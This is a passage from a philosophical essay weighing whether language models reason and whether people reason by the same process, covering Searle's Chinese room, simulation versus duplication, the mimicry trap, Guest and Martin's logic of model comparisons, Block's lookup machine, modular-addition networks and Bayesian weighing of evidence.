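He also answers questions about English stories just as well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. He runs the program without understanding the Chinese stories, so running the program is not enough for understanding. A computer that runs the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the Chinese stories either.

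Searle thought a person could follow the rules of any program without understanding what they were for, so a better program would not produce understanding. His argument therefore applies to language models too. A person who knew no Chinese could in principle do a model's arithmetic by hand from a printout of its weights, and write down a sensible Chinese character without knowing what it meant. For a model with 70 billion weights, each token would take roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions, or more than 4,000 years of work at one per second.

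Searle's argument is about understanding, or more exactly intentionality, which is philosophers' word for the way beliefs and desires are *about* something. He says much less about reasoning, though he does mention that he answers in English by making inferences from the content of the story and in Chinese only by matching shapes. To get from "the computer does not understand" to "the computer does not reason", one has to assume that nobody can draw conclusions about hamburgers without knowing what hamburgers are, an extra premise that many people will find obvious.

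### The systems reply

When Searle tried the example on AI researchers, those at Berkeley answered that the man is only one part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored characters, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro supports this reply in *The Mimicry Trap* by pointing out that a person understands things even though no single neuron in the brain does.

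Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the characters and does all the work in his head. He can even leave the room and work outdoors. He still understands no Chinese, and Searle concludes that the system doesn't either, because every part of it is now in him. Some defenders of the reply say that the man now contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replies that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one includes the knowledge that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one includes only rules about which squiggle comes after another.

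Memorising the rules answers the objection that the man was only a part of the system, but Searle's conclusion still doesn't follow, because a whole can lack an ability that something inside it has. A modern computer can run a program that imitates a 1980s computer, which can in turn run a chess program. The imitating program contains only rules for how the old machine's circuits behave, and none for chess, yet the machine it imitates can play chess. The thought experiment doesn't rule out the strange possibility that the man likewise carries out a process that understands Chinese without understanding any himself.

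The systems reply, however, gives no reason to think that the system *does* understand. Searle objects that its defenders infer understanding from the right answers and the program that produces them, and he is right that this assumes what they need to prove. By that standard, he adds, the stomach would understand too, since one can describe it as processing information. Neither the Chinese room nor the systems reply settles whether a program can understand.

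### Storm, digestion, chess, addition and proof

Searle's more general charge is that people confuse simulation with duplication, where duplicating a thing means producing another instance of it. Nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave anyone drenched, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything. The main counter-argument is that storms are a misleading example, because simulating some processes, such as addition, does produce another instance of them.

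A weather model divides the air into boxes, stores numbers for the temperature, pressure and moisture in each, and calculates how they will change. A storm consists of moving air and water. The model contains neither, and using smaller boxes would improve the forecast without changing that.

Similarly, a program could track every molecule of starch as enzymes break it down into sugar, but it would not feed anyone. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2012) grants that a working stomach carries out some computation, as every physical system does. But that computation isn't what makes the process digestion, since a computer could carry it out without breaking down any food.

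A program that simulates a chess player by receiving moves and replying with its own is playing real chess, and may well win. Chess doesn't require wooden pieces, because a bishop is defined by how the rules allow it to move. But playing real chess doesn't show that the program thinks as a human player does. Deep Blue, for example, found its moves in a different way from a grandmaster.

Nobody can water a garden with simulated rain, but a simulated calculator gives real sums. If a phone simulates the circuits of an old pocket calculator and someone enters 27 + 15, the answer is 42, and the user can rely on it when paying a bill.

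Searle's remarks about arithmetic suggest different answers to whether computers really calculate. He says that a computer that prints 4 when someone types in 2 plus 2 has no idea that "4" means 4. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, weak AI, the view Searle contrasts with strong AI, holds that even a computer's calculation is only "as-if calculation". Yet Searle also writes that his desk adding machine has calculating capacities but no intentionality. That seems the better description, and it allows a system to calculate without understanding numbers. If reasoning is like calculation in this respect, a network could reason without understanding what it reasons about.

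Proof is a less clear example, because the word can mean either a finished argument or the activity of finding one. A program that simulates a mathematician and prints a valid proof has printed a real proof, which anyone can check without knowing what wrote it. But a string of random symbols could also, by a very unlikely coincidence, be a valid proof, and nobody would have reasoned. Reasoning is something a system does, and a correct result doesn't establish that the system did it.

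These cases suggest that a simulation of a thing is also an instance of it when the thing is defined by a pattern of organisation or a result, and the simulation preserves that pattern or result. A storm is defined partly by what it is made of, so no computer simulation can be one. Chess is defined by a pattern of moves under rules, which a program can preserve. A simulation can also leave out the pattern that matters. An animated film of a girl adding 27 and 15 on a blackboard shows every step of the sum, but the film is not adding, because it would show the same digits whatever numbers anyone gave it.

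The philosopher John Haugeland made a similar distinction with diamonds. A simulated diamond, such as a piece of cut glass, only looks like a diamond, while a synthetic diamond is a real diamond made in a laboratory. Haugeland suggested that machine intelligence might be synthetic in this sense, real intelligence produced in a new way. The comparison separates the complaint that AI is artificial from the complaint that it imitates only the surface of intelligence. If the comparison holds, only the second is a reason to deny that the intelligence is real.

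A diamond must have the right crystal structure and be made of carbon. Silicon atoms form the same structure, but a silicon crystal is not a diamond. This doesn't settle whether the material matters for reasoning, but people who think a silicon chip could reason have to hold that reasoning is more like chess, which can be played with pieces of any material.

### Whether organisation is enough

Chalmers thinks that a model of reasoning is itself reasoning. He holds that any system whose parts interact in the same fine-grained pattern as those of a thinking brain would also think, whatever the parts were made of. He calls this pattern the system's causal topology. Flying and digestion are different, because a system can have the same causal topology as a bird or a stomach without flying or digesting food.

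Searle had already considered such a case and drawn the opposite conclusion. He imagined a man operating a huge set of water pipes, in which every connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to open and close, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. According to Searle, there is no understanding anywhere in this arrangement, because it copies the formal structure of the brain's activity but not the brain's power to produce understanding. He did not say what that power consists in. He thought other materials might have it, and that this was an empirical question, like whether photosynthesis could work with a different chemistry.

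The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, also holds that a computer can simulate the causal structure of thought but cannot implement it. His blog post *Symbols, Objects and Features* gives the example of a simulated coconut. With the right goggles and gloves, a person could see and handle it, but the computer would still contain only symbols that people can interpret as a coconut. This is true of coconuts, as it is of storms, but it doesn't show that thought is like them. Harnad groups thought with them because he ties thinking to feeling, and suspects that feeling depends on physical dynamics as well as computation. Anyone who accepts that a person can draw a conclusion without feeling anything in particular can deny that this argument applies to reasoning.

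A different worry is that organisation is too easy to attribute. As the philosopher Frances Egan explains, Searle and Hilary Putnam argued that every physical system implements every computation, which would make it trivial to say that the brain computes anything. Someone could label the successive states of a stone so that they spelled out the steps of 27 + 15. Chalmers responds with a stricter account of implementation, on which the system's states must cause one another in the way the computation requires, including in cases that never came up. If the starting number had been 28, a calculator would have given 43, but the stone's states would not have changed to match, so its labels would have been wrong.

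Even if Chalmers is right, his principle does not directly apply to language models, because they do not share a brain's fine-grained organisation. Their makers did not copy neurons or program in a theory of reasoning, the way meteorologists program the physics of air into a weather model. At most, a language model shares a coarser pattern with a human reasoner. For example, both might reach an intermediate conclusion and combine it with another piece of information, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when it got from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

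A coarse pattern may well be enough for reasoning, but relying on one makes the identity argument harder to complete. The less detailed a definition of reasoning is, the more easily a network will satisfy it, and the less we can conclude from that about how people reason. A calculator and a child with a pencil can both add, but taking the calculator apart wouldn't reveal the child's method.

### Disagreement about language models

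Hendrik Kempt and Alon Lavie argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* that imitating reasoning can be enough to count as reasoning. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. A model that imitates a person thinking aloud can use its earlier steps to reach new ones, and sometimes correct its mistakes, so it can arrive at information nobody gave it. Children also learn to reason partly by copying people who are better at it, and adults often rely on rules of thumb they could not justify.

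Kempt and Lavie still regard this as fundamentally different from human reasoning. They say models lack common sense and grounding in experience, which makes their reasoning brittle. They would rather ask whether a model reasons at a human *level* than in a human way. Their position supports the third step of the identity argument and counts against the fourth, that people use the same kind of process. Its weak point is the phrase "intellectual capacity". A printer can also produce information that is new to its owner, and the definition excludes the printer only if we already know which capacities are intellectual.

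Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, uses stricter definitions of reasoning, such as "thinking about something in a logical manner", and comes to the opposite conclusion. He describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a function that takes the current text, x, and assigns a probability, κ(y | x), to each possible continuation, y. Everything the model does next depends on x, which has a maximum length.

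Højer proposes two ways to measure how logical such a system is. The first is to change the text in a way that makes no logical difference, such as swapping the order of two premises, and measure how far the probabilities shift. This shift, ε, would be zero in a perfectly consistent model. The second is to check how likely the model is to follow a valid rule. Given "If it rains, the match is off" and "It is raining", the probability of "The match is off" should be at least 1 − δ, where δ is small. If δ is 0.01, the model draws the right conclusion at least 99 times in 100. Training does not directly enforce low values of ε and δ, and a model achieves them only to the extent that it has learned the regularities in its data. Højer therefore prefers to say that models perform "inference", in the statistical sense of making predictions from data. He adds that good results on his measures would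 only illustrate the stability of the kernel.

He is right that a low error rate doesn't show how a system gets its answers. But the Markov description doesn't show that reasoning is absent either. A pocket calculator can add, even though its next state also depends only on its current state and the key pressed. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and room for 100,000 of them could receive up to 10^500,000 different full-length texts. No table could hold the probabilities for all of these, so the model must compute them, and many different computations could produce the same probabilities. Some of those computations might include steps that deserve to be called reasoning.

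In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Luciano Floridi and three colleagues focus on abduction, reasoning from evidence to a likely explanation. In one example, Alice finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor next to a spilt cup of coffee. A model suggests that he slipped on the coffee or fainted and dropped the cup, and rates the slip as more plausible. Floridi and his colleagues say that the model is copying how people write about such cases. In their view, a person who sees smoke infers a real fire, whereas a model predicts the word "fire" because "smoke" and "fire" often occur together as effect and cause. They describe the models as having an abductive appearance and a stochastic core, meaning one that runs on probabilities.

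They also observe that a model on its own does not check its guesses against the world. This is a real limitation, but an odd reason to deny that the model reasons. A detective who hears about Bob over the telephone can't inspect the kitchen, but we would still say the detective is reasoning, though from poor evidence. Their other explanation, that models do well because they have seen many similar examples, is less convincing now that models have begun to settle open problems in mathematics.

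In *Has AI Succeeded?*, William Rapaport (2026) is more interested in whether people take a model to be intelligent than in what intelligence really is. He compares the Turing test to a televised cooking contest, in which the result depends on the judges' tastes as well as the food. He also notes that words widen in meaning. In 1936 Turing used "computer" only for people who calculated, and by 1950 he was distinguishing digital computers from human ones. "Thinking" may widen in the same way. But if models come to count as reasoners because usage has changed, we will not have discovered anything about human reasoning from their success. Rapaport himself says that thinking a language model intelligent tells us more about ourselves, as its judges, than about the model or about intelligence.

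### What could change a sceptic's mind

Gilestro suspects that no evidence would convince many sceptics. He calls this the mimicry trap. A person who is already sure that some kind of being cannot be intelligent meets behaviour that would normally be evidence of intelligence, and explains it away as imitation to keep the original belief.

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved young woman in Boston. Local printers refused to publish her poems in 1772 because they did not believe that an African had written them. Eighteen prominent Bostonians questioned her and signed a statement that she was the author. Thomas Jefferson later wrote that religion had produced a Phillis Wheatley but "could not produce a poet". Nothing she wrote could have changed his mind, because he had already decided the matter based on his view of Africans. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing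 only the form of the mistake, and is not comparing the wrongs done to enslaved people with anything at issue in AI. He finds the same pattern in his own field, the study of insects. In one experiment, bumblebees watched another bee roll a distant ball to a target for a reward. They later chose a nearer ball, so they weren't simply copying, but sceptics still attributed such behaviour to reflexes.

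Gilestro therefore asks sceptics to suppose that language models go on improving, and to say at what point they would concede that the models are no longer merely imitating intelligence. He sets three conditions on the answer:

- It must describe a test that someone could in principle carry out, with a measurable outcome. "Genuine understanding" alone won't do.
- It must apply equally to people and animals, so that a person who passed would also count as intelligent on that ground.
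- The sceptic must choose it before the evidence arrives, and accept the verdict if a model passes.

Gilestro thinks Floridi's earlier work fails this challenge. Floridi argued that intelligence requires processing meanings and that language models process only the form of text, so they are not intelligent. Gilestro objects that no experiment can bear on this conclusion unless Floridi says what would show that a model was processing meanings.

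A sceptic can meet the challenge by naming a criterion for the process as well as the answers. One candidate is that changing an intermediate step must change the reasoner's conclusion in the way logic would predict. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed a test of this kind on the question about Dallas, but it would have failed on the cosine problem, where it worked backwards from a suggested answer. People also work backwards from conclusions they want to reach, so the criterion cannot require perfection. But a sceptic could reasonably ask for success on most problems of a certain difficulty, and then wait for the results. Gilestro accepts this sort of scepticism, and leaves open, for example, whether a model's words need a connection to perception and action.

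A bolder sceptic can reject the challenge. However much weather models improved, nobody would believe that a simulated storm was a storm, and nobody calls this a prejudice against computers. If reasoning is like a storm, the sceptic may be just as firm about reasoning. Gilestro's conditions seem compulsory partly because he defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals across many environments. This definition is about what a system can do, so it groups intelligence with chess rather than storms from the start. He does not claim that it is the only legitimate definition.

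But this reply requires the sceptic to say what a simulation of reasoning lacks. A simulated storm lacks water and wind, and anyone can check whether they are there. Searle's candidate for what simulated reasoning lacks is the brain's causal power to produce understanding, but he gives no way of detecting it apart from its effects and a resemblance to human brains. When people assess a piece of reasoning, they ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises and whether the reasoner reached it because of them. They don't ask what the reasoner is made of. For reasoning in the modest sense of drawing conclusions from premises, the comparison with chess and addition is therefore more plausible than the comparison with a storm, though reaching a conclusion *because of* the premises may demand more than current networks do.

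### What each answer would mean for people

If the objection is sound, the identity argument fails at its third step, because a network that doesn't reason can't reveal what reasoning is merely by producing the same answers. But the objection doesn't show that human reasoning is more than a mechanism, and Searle did not think that it was. He said that a machine could obviously think, because "we are precisely such machines". He denied only that running the right program is enough for thinking. He also accused strong AI of a kind of dualism, since it treats the mind as independent of the brain's physical make-up.

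Whether the network reasons and whether people use the same kind of process are independent questions. The most awkward combination of answers for sceptics is that the network doesn't reason although people use the same process. Someone who dismisses networks as mere pattern-matchers, and then learns from Studdiford and Lupyan that people rely heavily on pattern-matching too, is close to this position. To avoid it, they must say either that people don't reason either, at least in those cases, or that human reasoning requires something in addition to the process, as Searle believed about understanding.

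| | People use the same kind of process | People use a different kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| The network reasons | Human reasoning is a process of the network's kind. The identity argument needs this result, but "nothing more than" still requires a separate argument. | A mechanism can reason, and there is more than one way to do it, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Human reasoning is not the network's mechanism, though it may be another one. |
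| The network does not reason | Either people do not reason, or their reasoning depends on something besides this process, such as understanding what the premises mean. | The network's success reveals little about what human reasoning is. Human reasoning may still be a mechanism of some other kind. |

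## From matching answers to a matching process

The fourth step of the identity argument, the same-process claim, is that people produce reasoning-like behaviour by the same kind of process as a network. Many people who believe this have never compared the two processes. They infer from the similar results that a person who argues well must be doing what the machine does. The strength of that inference depends on how many other processes could have produced the same results.

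### Language that continues itself

Elan Barenholtz, a psychologist at Florida Atlantic University, has defended a version of the claim at length. In *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, he asks readers to imagine archaeologists who dig up clay tablets in an unknown script. Someone finds an algorithm that derives the text on the right side of each tablet from the text on the left. Nobody can read the tablets, but the symbols evidently have enough structure that some can be predicted from others. He thinks language models have revealed the same thing about our own language. A model can talk even though it has never seen red and has only learned where the word "red" falls in relation to "blood", "firetruck" and "stop". Barenholtz calls data "autogenerative" when their internal patterns are enough to produce more data of the same kind.

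In Thoughtforms Life's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, Barenholtz extends this claim about language to people. He says that if language can continue itself in a model, "then that's how it's operating in us as well", though he admits that this is very controversial.

Barenholtz proposes that the brain may exploit the same predictive structure as an LLM, generating words on the basis of the words before them. Bishop and Cowley (2026), in *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*, quote his disclaimer that "it's not that the brain is literally an LLM". He doesn't think that the brain splits text into tokens as models do, and he accepts that perception affects speech, rather as a prompt affects a model. When a friend walks in, for example, a speaker may break off and say hello. He is confident that people produce speech word by word from what came before, and more tentative in suggesting that perception,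 movement and thought work in a similar way. The abstract of *Nature's Memory*, a Wolfram Institute talk he took part in, includes inference among the things that next-token prediction can generate, so the proposal extends to at least some reasoning. He is sometimes less careful, as in a reply to a reader of his newsletter, where he writes that "human language is also an LLM", one that lives alongside an "animal" intelligence that feels.

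His main argument is that prediction is sufficient to produce language. He says it would be "extremely surprising" for language to contain the structure for its own generation if people produced it by some other means, such as rules of grammar and knowledge of the world. He adds that if next-token generation solves language, it "seems unreasonable" to propose a completely different mechanism in humans.

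But a predictable record can come from a process that makes no predictions. Anyone with a long enough list of a harbour's past high tides can also work out the next ones from the pattern, without having heard of the moon, even though the gravity of the moon and the sun causes the tides. Almost any orderly process leaves a record with patterns in it, so we should expect to find them in text even if people speak from grammar, knowledge and purposes. Many researchers were surprised by how much a machine could do with the patterns in text, which gives Barenholtz some support, but not much.

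Two of his own remarks weaken the inference from language to people. He accepts that a model could generate text by diffusion, guessing many tokens at once instead of one after another, and still rely on the same structure. The structure of language therefore does not determine the process that uses it. He also compares the models to jello, which takes the shape of its mould. If that is right, we can learn from the models' success about the mould, which is language, but rather little about anything else that might fill it.

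Bishop and Cowley are sympathetic to the theory, but they locate the structure in the corpus, the accumulated traces of past conversations. They treat this structure as independent of any particular person or implementation. They add that speakers say what fits the context, but also exercise judgement and can be right about the world. On this reading, Barenholtz has described a resource that speakers draw on, and how they draw on it is still an open question.

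### Capraro's charge of bias

Valerio Capraro argues against inferring similar minds from similar output. People have long taken fluent speech as a sign of a human mind. Now that machines speak fluently, Capraro suggests, people may reverse that inference and conclude that humans think like the machines. He proposes two reasons why this "LLMorphism" might spread. People who notice one likeness between two things tend to assume others, and they tend to describe the mind in terms of the latest technology, as earlier generations did with hydraulics and computers. For example, someone who misremembers an appointment and says "I must have hallucinated it" is borrowing a word from AI.

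He accepts some comparisons, since people also predict, imitate one another and recombine what they have learned. In his view, the bias begins when someone treats these partial similarities as a general account of human thought, leaving out bodies, emotions, personal history and thinking without words.

Capraro has no data yet on the belief's spread or effects, and he presents its consequences as hypotheses. Even with such data, explaining why people find a belief attractive would not show that it is false. Since he defines LLMorphism as a *biased* belief, the label can't settle whether Barenholtz, or anyone else, is wrong. That depends on Capraro's other point, that similar output does not entail similar cognitive architecture. This is true, but entailment is a very high standard. Similar output can still be evidence of similar architecture, just as a wet street is evidence of rain without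 entailing it.

### The conditional and its converse

Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, examine the inference more exactly. Olivia Guest, who also worked on the intractability proof, and Andrea Martin studied how researchers argue in cognitive computational neuroscience, a field that uses neural networks as models of the brain. They wrote out a common pattern of argument in formal terms:

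1. If a model correlates with data on human behaviour or brain activity, then it does what humans do.
2. This model correlates with the data.
3. So this model does what humans do.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines must accept the third. Anyone who accepts the first line must also accept its contrapositive: if a model does *not* do what humans do, then it does not correlate with human data. Guest and Martin observe that researchers avoid applying the contrapositive. Their example is adversarial images, which are pictures altered in ways people cannot see. A network that classifies ordinary photographs much as people do may label an altered picture of an obvious panda a gibbon. In that respect it doesn't do what humans do. Researchers who applied the contrapositive would have to conclude that the network never matched people on ordinary photographs either. Instead,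 researchers tend to say that it needs different training or an extra component, and they keep using it as a model of human vision.

Researchers are right not to draw the absurd conclusion, because the network did match people on ordinary photographs. But a model that matches the data without doing what humans do is a counterexample to the conditional. To be consistent, they must give up the conditional and, with it, the argument from the model's successes. If they apply the conditional only to successes and set it aside for failures, no result can count against the model.

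Guest and Martin think that the usable conditional runs the other way: if a model does what humans do, then it will correlate with human data. This is much more plausible, since the same process should give similar results, at least when the task and previous experience are similar. But inferring a shared process from a match would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent, like concluding from a wet lawn that it rained, when a sprinkler could have wet it. The conditional does let researchers infer a different process from a *mismatch*, once they have ruled out other explanations, such as a blurred image or an unclear question. By this logic, failures should count for more than successes, which is the opposite of the practice that Guest and Martin describe.

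Guest and Martin's best illustration is a pair of mantelpiece clocks that look the same and show the same time, though one runs on clockwork and the other on a microchip. You can't learn what is inside one by opening the other. They also use the clocks to construct a bad argument from analogy: clockwork clocks show the time and need winding, digital clocks show the time, so digital clocks need winding.

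Some analogies are sound. Guest and Martin take an example from the philosopher John Norton. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of an element knows it for every other sample, but someone who melts one piece of wax does not know the melting point of all wax, because different waxes contain different substances. The two inferences have the same form, and only facts about elements and wax make the first one safe. Whether we can infer our own method of reasoning from a network's likewise depends on facts about reasoning. If there is really only one practical way to reason well, a network's method is a good guide to ours. Barenholtz in effect assumes this when he calls a second mechanism unreasonable, and Futrell and Mahowald lean toward it when they expect systems that face the same hard problem to converge.

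### Different workings behind the same answers

The most extreme case on the side of wax is an imaginary machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, wanted to show that no behaviour is enough for intelligence, however good it is. He begins with the fact that people can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A vast team of programmers lists all those in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine then holds a conversation as follows:

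1. A judge types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
3. The judge types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence.

It can continue like this for the whole hour without giving a foolish reply. Block still concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because it only looks things up. Any clever pun it makes came from one of the programmers.

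The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disagrees with Block and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If he is right, the machine is not a perfect mimic, and the example proves less than Block thought.

Block also imagines Martians who act and talk just as we do but whose minds work very differently. He says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. The example shows that the third and fourth steps of the identity argument require different evidence. On Block's view, a system only has to avoid the wrong kinds of process to count as intelligent, such as the lookup machine's method of finding replies in a list, but it has to share the particular process that people use to support the same-process claim. A network could therefore be intelligent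 without reasoning the way people do.

Nobody could build the lookup machine, because there are too many possible conversations to store, just as no table could hold all of a language model's probabilities. The example therefore shows that identical answers *can* come from a different process, but not how often they do.

Small neural networks provide a real case. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, MIT researchers Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock face, so that 10 + 3 = 1. They used 59 numbers, but a twelve-hour clock is easier to picture. Earlier work had found that networks can solve such sums by placing the numbers round a circle and adding their angles. On a clock face, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. These add up to 390 degrees, which is the same as 30, where 1 sits. Zhong and colleagues call this method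 the Clock.

Some of their networks had learned another method, which they call the Pizza. It uses the point inside the circle halfway between the two numbers. For 5 and 8, this midpoint is in the direction of half past six. For 10 and 3, it is in the direction of half past twelve. These directions are opposite, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as do the midpoints of all the other pairs that add up to 1. Each possible answer has its own line, and the network finds the answer by working out which line the midpoint is closest to, like saying which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on. All the networks had the same training data, but small differences in design, such as the strength of the attention mechanism, could determine which method a network learned.

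A count of right answers would not reveal the difference, but the researchers could work out where the two methods ought to diverge. When two numbers are directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which is on every line at once. A Pizza network should therefore be less sure of its answer when the numbers are nearly opposite, and a Clock network should not care how far apart they are. The formulas for the score that a network gives to a possible answer c, when the inputs are a and b, make the same point:

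- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The constant w sets how the numbers are spaced round the circle. Both formulas are highest when c is the right answer, but the Pizza formula has an extra factor that depends on the distance between a and b and falls to zero when they are opposite each other. Zhong and colleagues tested the formulas on a network whose attention they had held constant, keeping only one of its circles of numbers at a time. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. They also found that such a network got only 32.8 per cent of the sums right with a single circle, but 91.4 per cent with three differently spaced circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

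More recently, however, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that both methods are versions of one abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when you divide it by 7, and 10 when you divide it by 13, it can only be 10. Similarly, each group of units in the network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is where the sets overlap. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) supports this with a geometric argument that the Pizza's internal representation is a flattened version of a shape that other networks learn in full.

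Whether two of these networks use the same process therefore depends on how detailed the description is. They do different things with the two points on the circle, but they follow the same broad strategy of overlapping candidates. This supports Futrell and Mahowald's expectation of convergence, but only weakly, because all the systems were neural networks that had learned the same sums by similar methods, and a brain differs from them much more than they differ from one another. Defenders of the identity argument could likewise find a match between people and networks by describing both more abstractly, but their conclusion would then be less informative.

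### How much a match should count

The best reply to Guest and Martin is that scientists infer causes from effects all the time. A geologist sees long parallel scratches on a rock and infers that a glacier once passed over it. As deduction, this commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent, but it is still good geology. Guest and Martin note that abduction, or inference to an explanation, has the same logical form as the fallacy, and recommend that researchers frame their arguments as abduction. So we should ask how much a match raises the probability of a shared process, rather than whether it proves one.

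Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

P(shared | match) = P(match | shared) × P(shared) ÷ [P(match | shared) × P(shared) + P(match | not shared) × P(not shared)]

Developers train neural networks on human writing and reward them for right answers, so the networks' answers would probably match people's whether or not they shared a process. Suppose that, before looking at any results, someone gives a 0.3 probability that people and networks share a process. Suppose also that the probability of a match is 0.9 if they do and 0.8 if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a shared process given a match is (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.325, which is only slightly higher than before.

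Now suppose the researchers find a signature, such as an odd pattern of mistakes, that would appear with probability 0.9 if the process is shared and 0.1 if it isn't. The probability that the process is shared becomes 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.07), or about 0.79. The numbers are invented, but the contrast between the two cases doesn't depend on their exact values.

| Evidence | Probability if the process is shared | Probability if it is not | Belief in a shared process if the evidence turns up | Belief if it does not |
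|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching answers | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.325 | 0.18 |
| A telling signature | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

The last column deals with the habit that Guest and Martin complain about. A researcher who counts successes as evidence for a claim must also count failures against it. If passing a test would raise someone's belief from 0.3 to 0.79, failing it must lower that belief, in this case to 0.05.

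Ten weak matches would raise the probability of the same-process claim from 0.3 to about 0.58 if they were independent, but they are not. A model that can do algebra will get most algebra problems right, however it does algebra, so after the first few successes, further ones add almost no evidence about its process. For the same reason, even the impressive proofs of late 2026 add little support for the same-process claim.

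The reply's weak point is where its numbers come from. "Not shared" covers every other way people might reason, including ways nobody has thought of, so it is hard to say what it predicts. Guest and Martin warn that abduction works only when there are good explanations to choose from, and they suspect that their field may not have any yet. Zhong and colleagues were in a better position because they could write down what both the Clock and the Pizza predicted. The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who began at 0.05 would reach only 0.32 after finding the telling signature, while Barenholtz would presumably begin well above 0.3.

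Barenholtz does offer signatures of the process as well as matching output. He points out that people produce and understand sentences bit by bit, that their effort depends on how predictable the words are, and that they stumble over garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. We would expect such stumbles from a system that works word by word, whether it predicts the next word or applies rules of grammar to each word as it arrives. Either would first take "the old man" for a phrase and then have to go back. The stumbles are therefore strong evidence against the idea that people wait for the end of a sentence before analysing it, but much weaker evidence for next-word prediction over grammar. The effect of predictability is perhaps stronger evidence for prediction, since a bare set of grammatical rules doesn't make one permissible word harder than another.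 But defenders of grammar can reply that people combine the rules with expectations about meaning.

### Weak and strong equivalence

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn drew a distinction that helps clarify what evidence is missing. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also run the same program, going through the same internal states on the way. An archived University of Southampton discussion, *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, stresses that strong equivalence does not require the same hardware. A brain and a computer could therefore be strongly equivalent, whereas the two mantelpiece clocks are only weakly equivalent.

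The identity argument needs strong equivalence. If people and networks were only weakly equivalent, we would learn that a network can do what people do, which is the sufficiency claim again, but not how people do it.

Strong equivalence also depends on which operations are basic for a system, meaning that it performs them without breaking them into simpler steps. Suppose one calculator has a circuit for multiplication and another multiplies by adding repeatedly. Both calculators accept the same instruction, "multiply 7 by 80", but the first carries it out in one step and the second in many. Cognitive scientists call a system's set of basic operations its architecture. LibreTexts' *Implementing Architectures* explains that researchers need extra behavioural evidence to show that a step is basic.

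Dawson's textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology* (2022) discusses three kinds of evidence for strong equivalence, which sums can illustrate. The first is relative complexity, or which problems are harder than which. A child who adds in columns should take longer over 27 + 15, which involves a carry, than over 21 + 18, which doesn't. A child who counts on from the first number should take longer over 21 + 18, because there are eighteen steps to count instead of fifteen. The order of difficulty can therefore distinguish the two methods even if both children get both sums right. The second kind of evidence is errors, such as the forgotten carry. The third is intermediate states, the partial results a system reaches before it finishes. Halfway through 27 + 15, the child who uses columns has a 2 and a carried 1, while the child who counts has reached about 34.

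Matching errors are weaker evidence of a shared process when one of the reasoners is a language model, because language models learned from human writing, which contains human mistakes and discussion of them. A model might give the popular wrong answer to a trick question because that answer is common in its training text, while people give it for a different reason. In the calculation, this raises the probability of a match even when the process is not shared, so an error that seemed distinctive is no stronger evidence than an ordinary match. Researchers can reduce the problem by using new questions whose typical errors nobody has written about. They can also compare things people seldom write down, such as how long each step takes or what a reasoner has worked out by the halfway point.

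The most convincing evidence would come from interfering with the process. If a reasoner depends on an intermediate result, disturbing that result should damage some answers and leave others alone. Researchers can do this precisely in a network, as they did when they exchanged Texas for California. With people they have to be less direct, and might ask volunteers to remember a string of letters while adding. If the volunteers hold the carried 1 in the same limited memory, the letters should slow them down more on 27 + 15 than on 21 + 18, which has no carry. To support the same-process claim, such an experiment would have to find a pattern in people that the network's method predicts and rival accounts of human reasoning do not.

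## How closely the process in networks resembles the process in people

Since 2025, several groups have given people and language models the same problems and looked for signs of a shared process, mostly by comparing which problems take longest and which mistakes each makes. Some of the matches are striking, but explanations other than a shared process often fit them just as well.

### Which problems take longest

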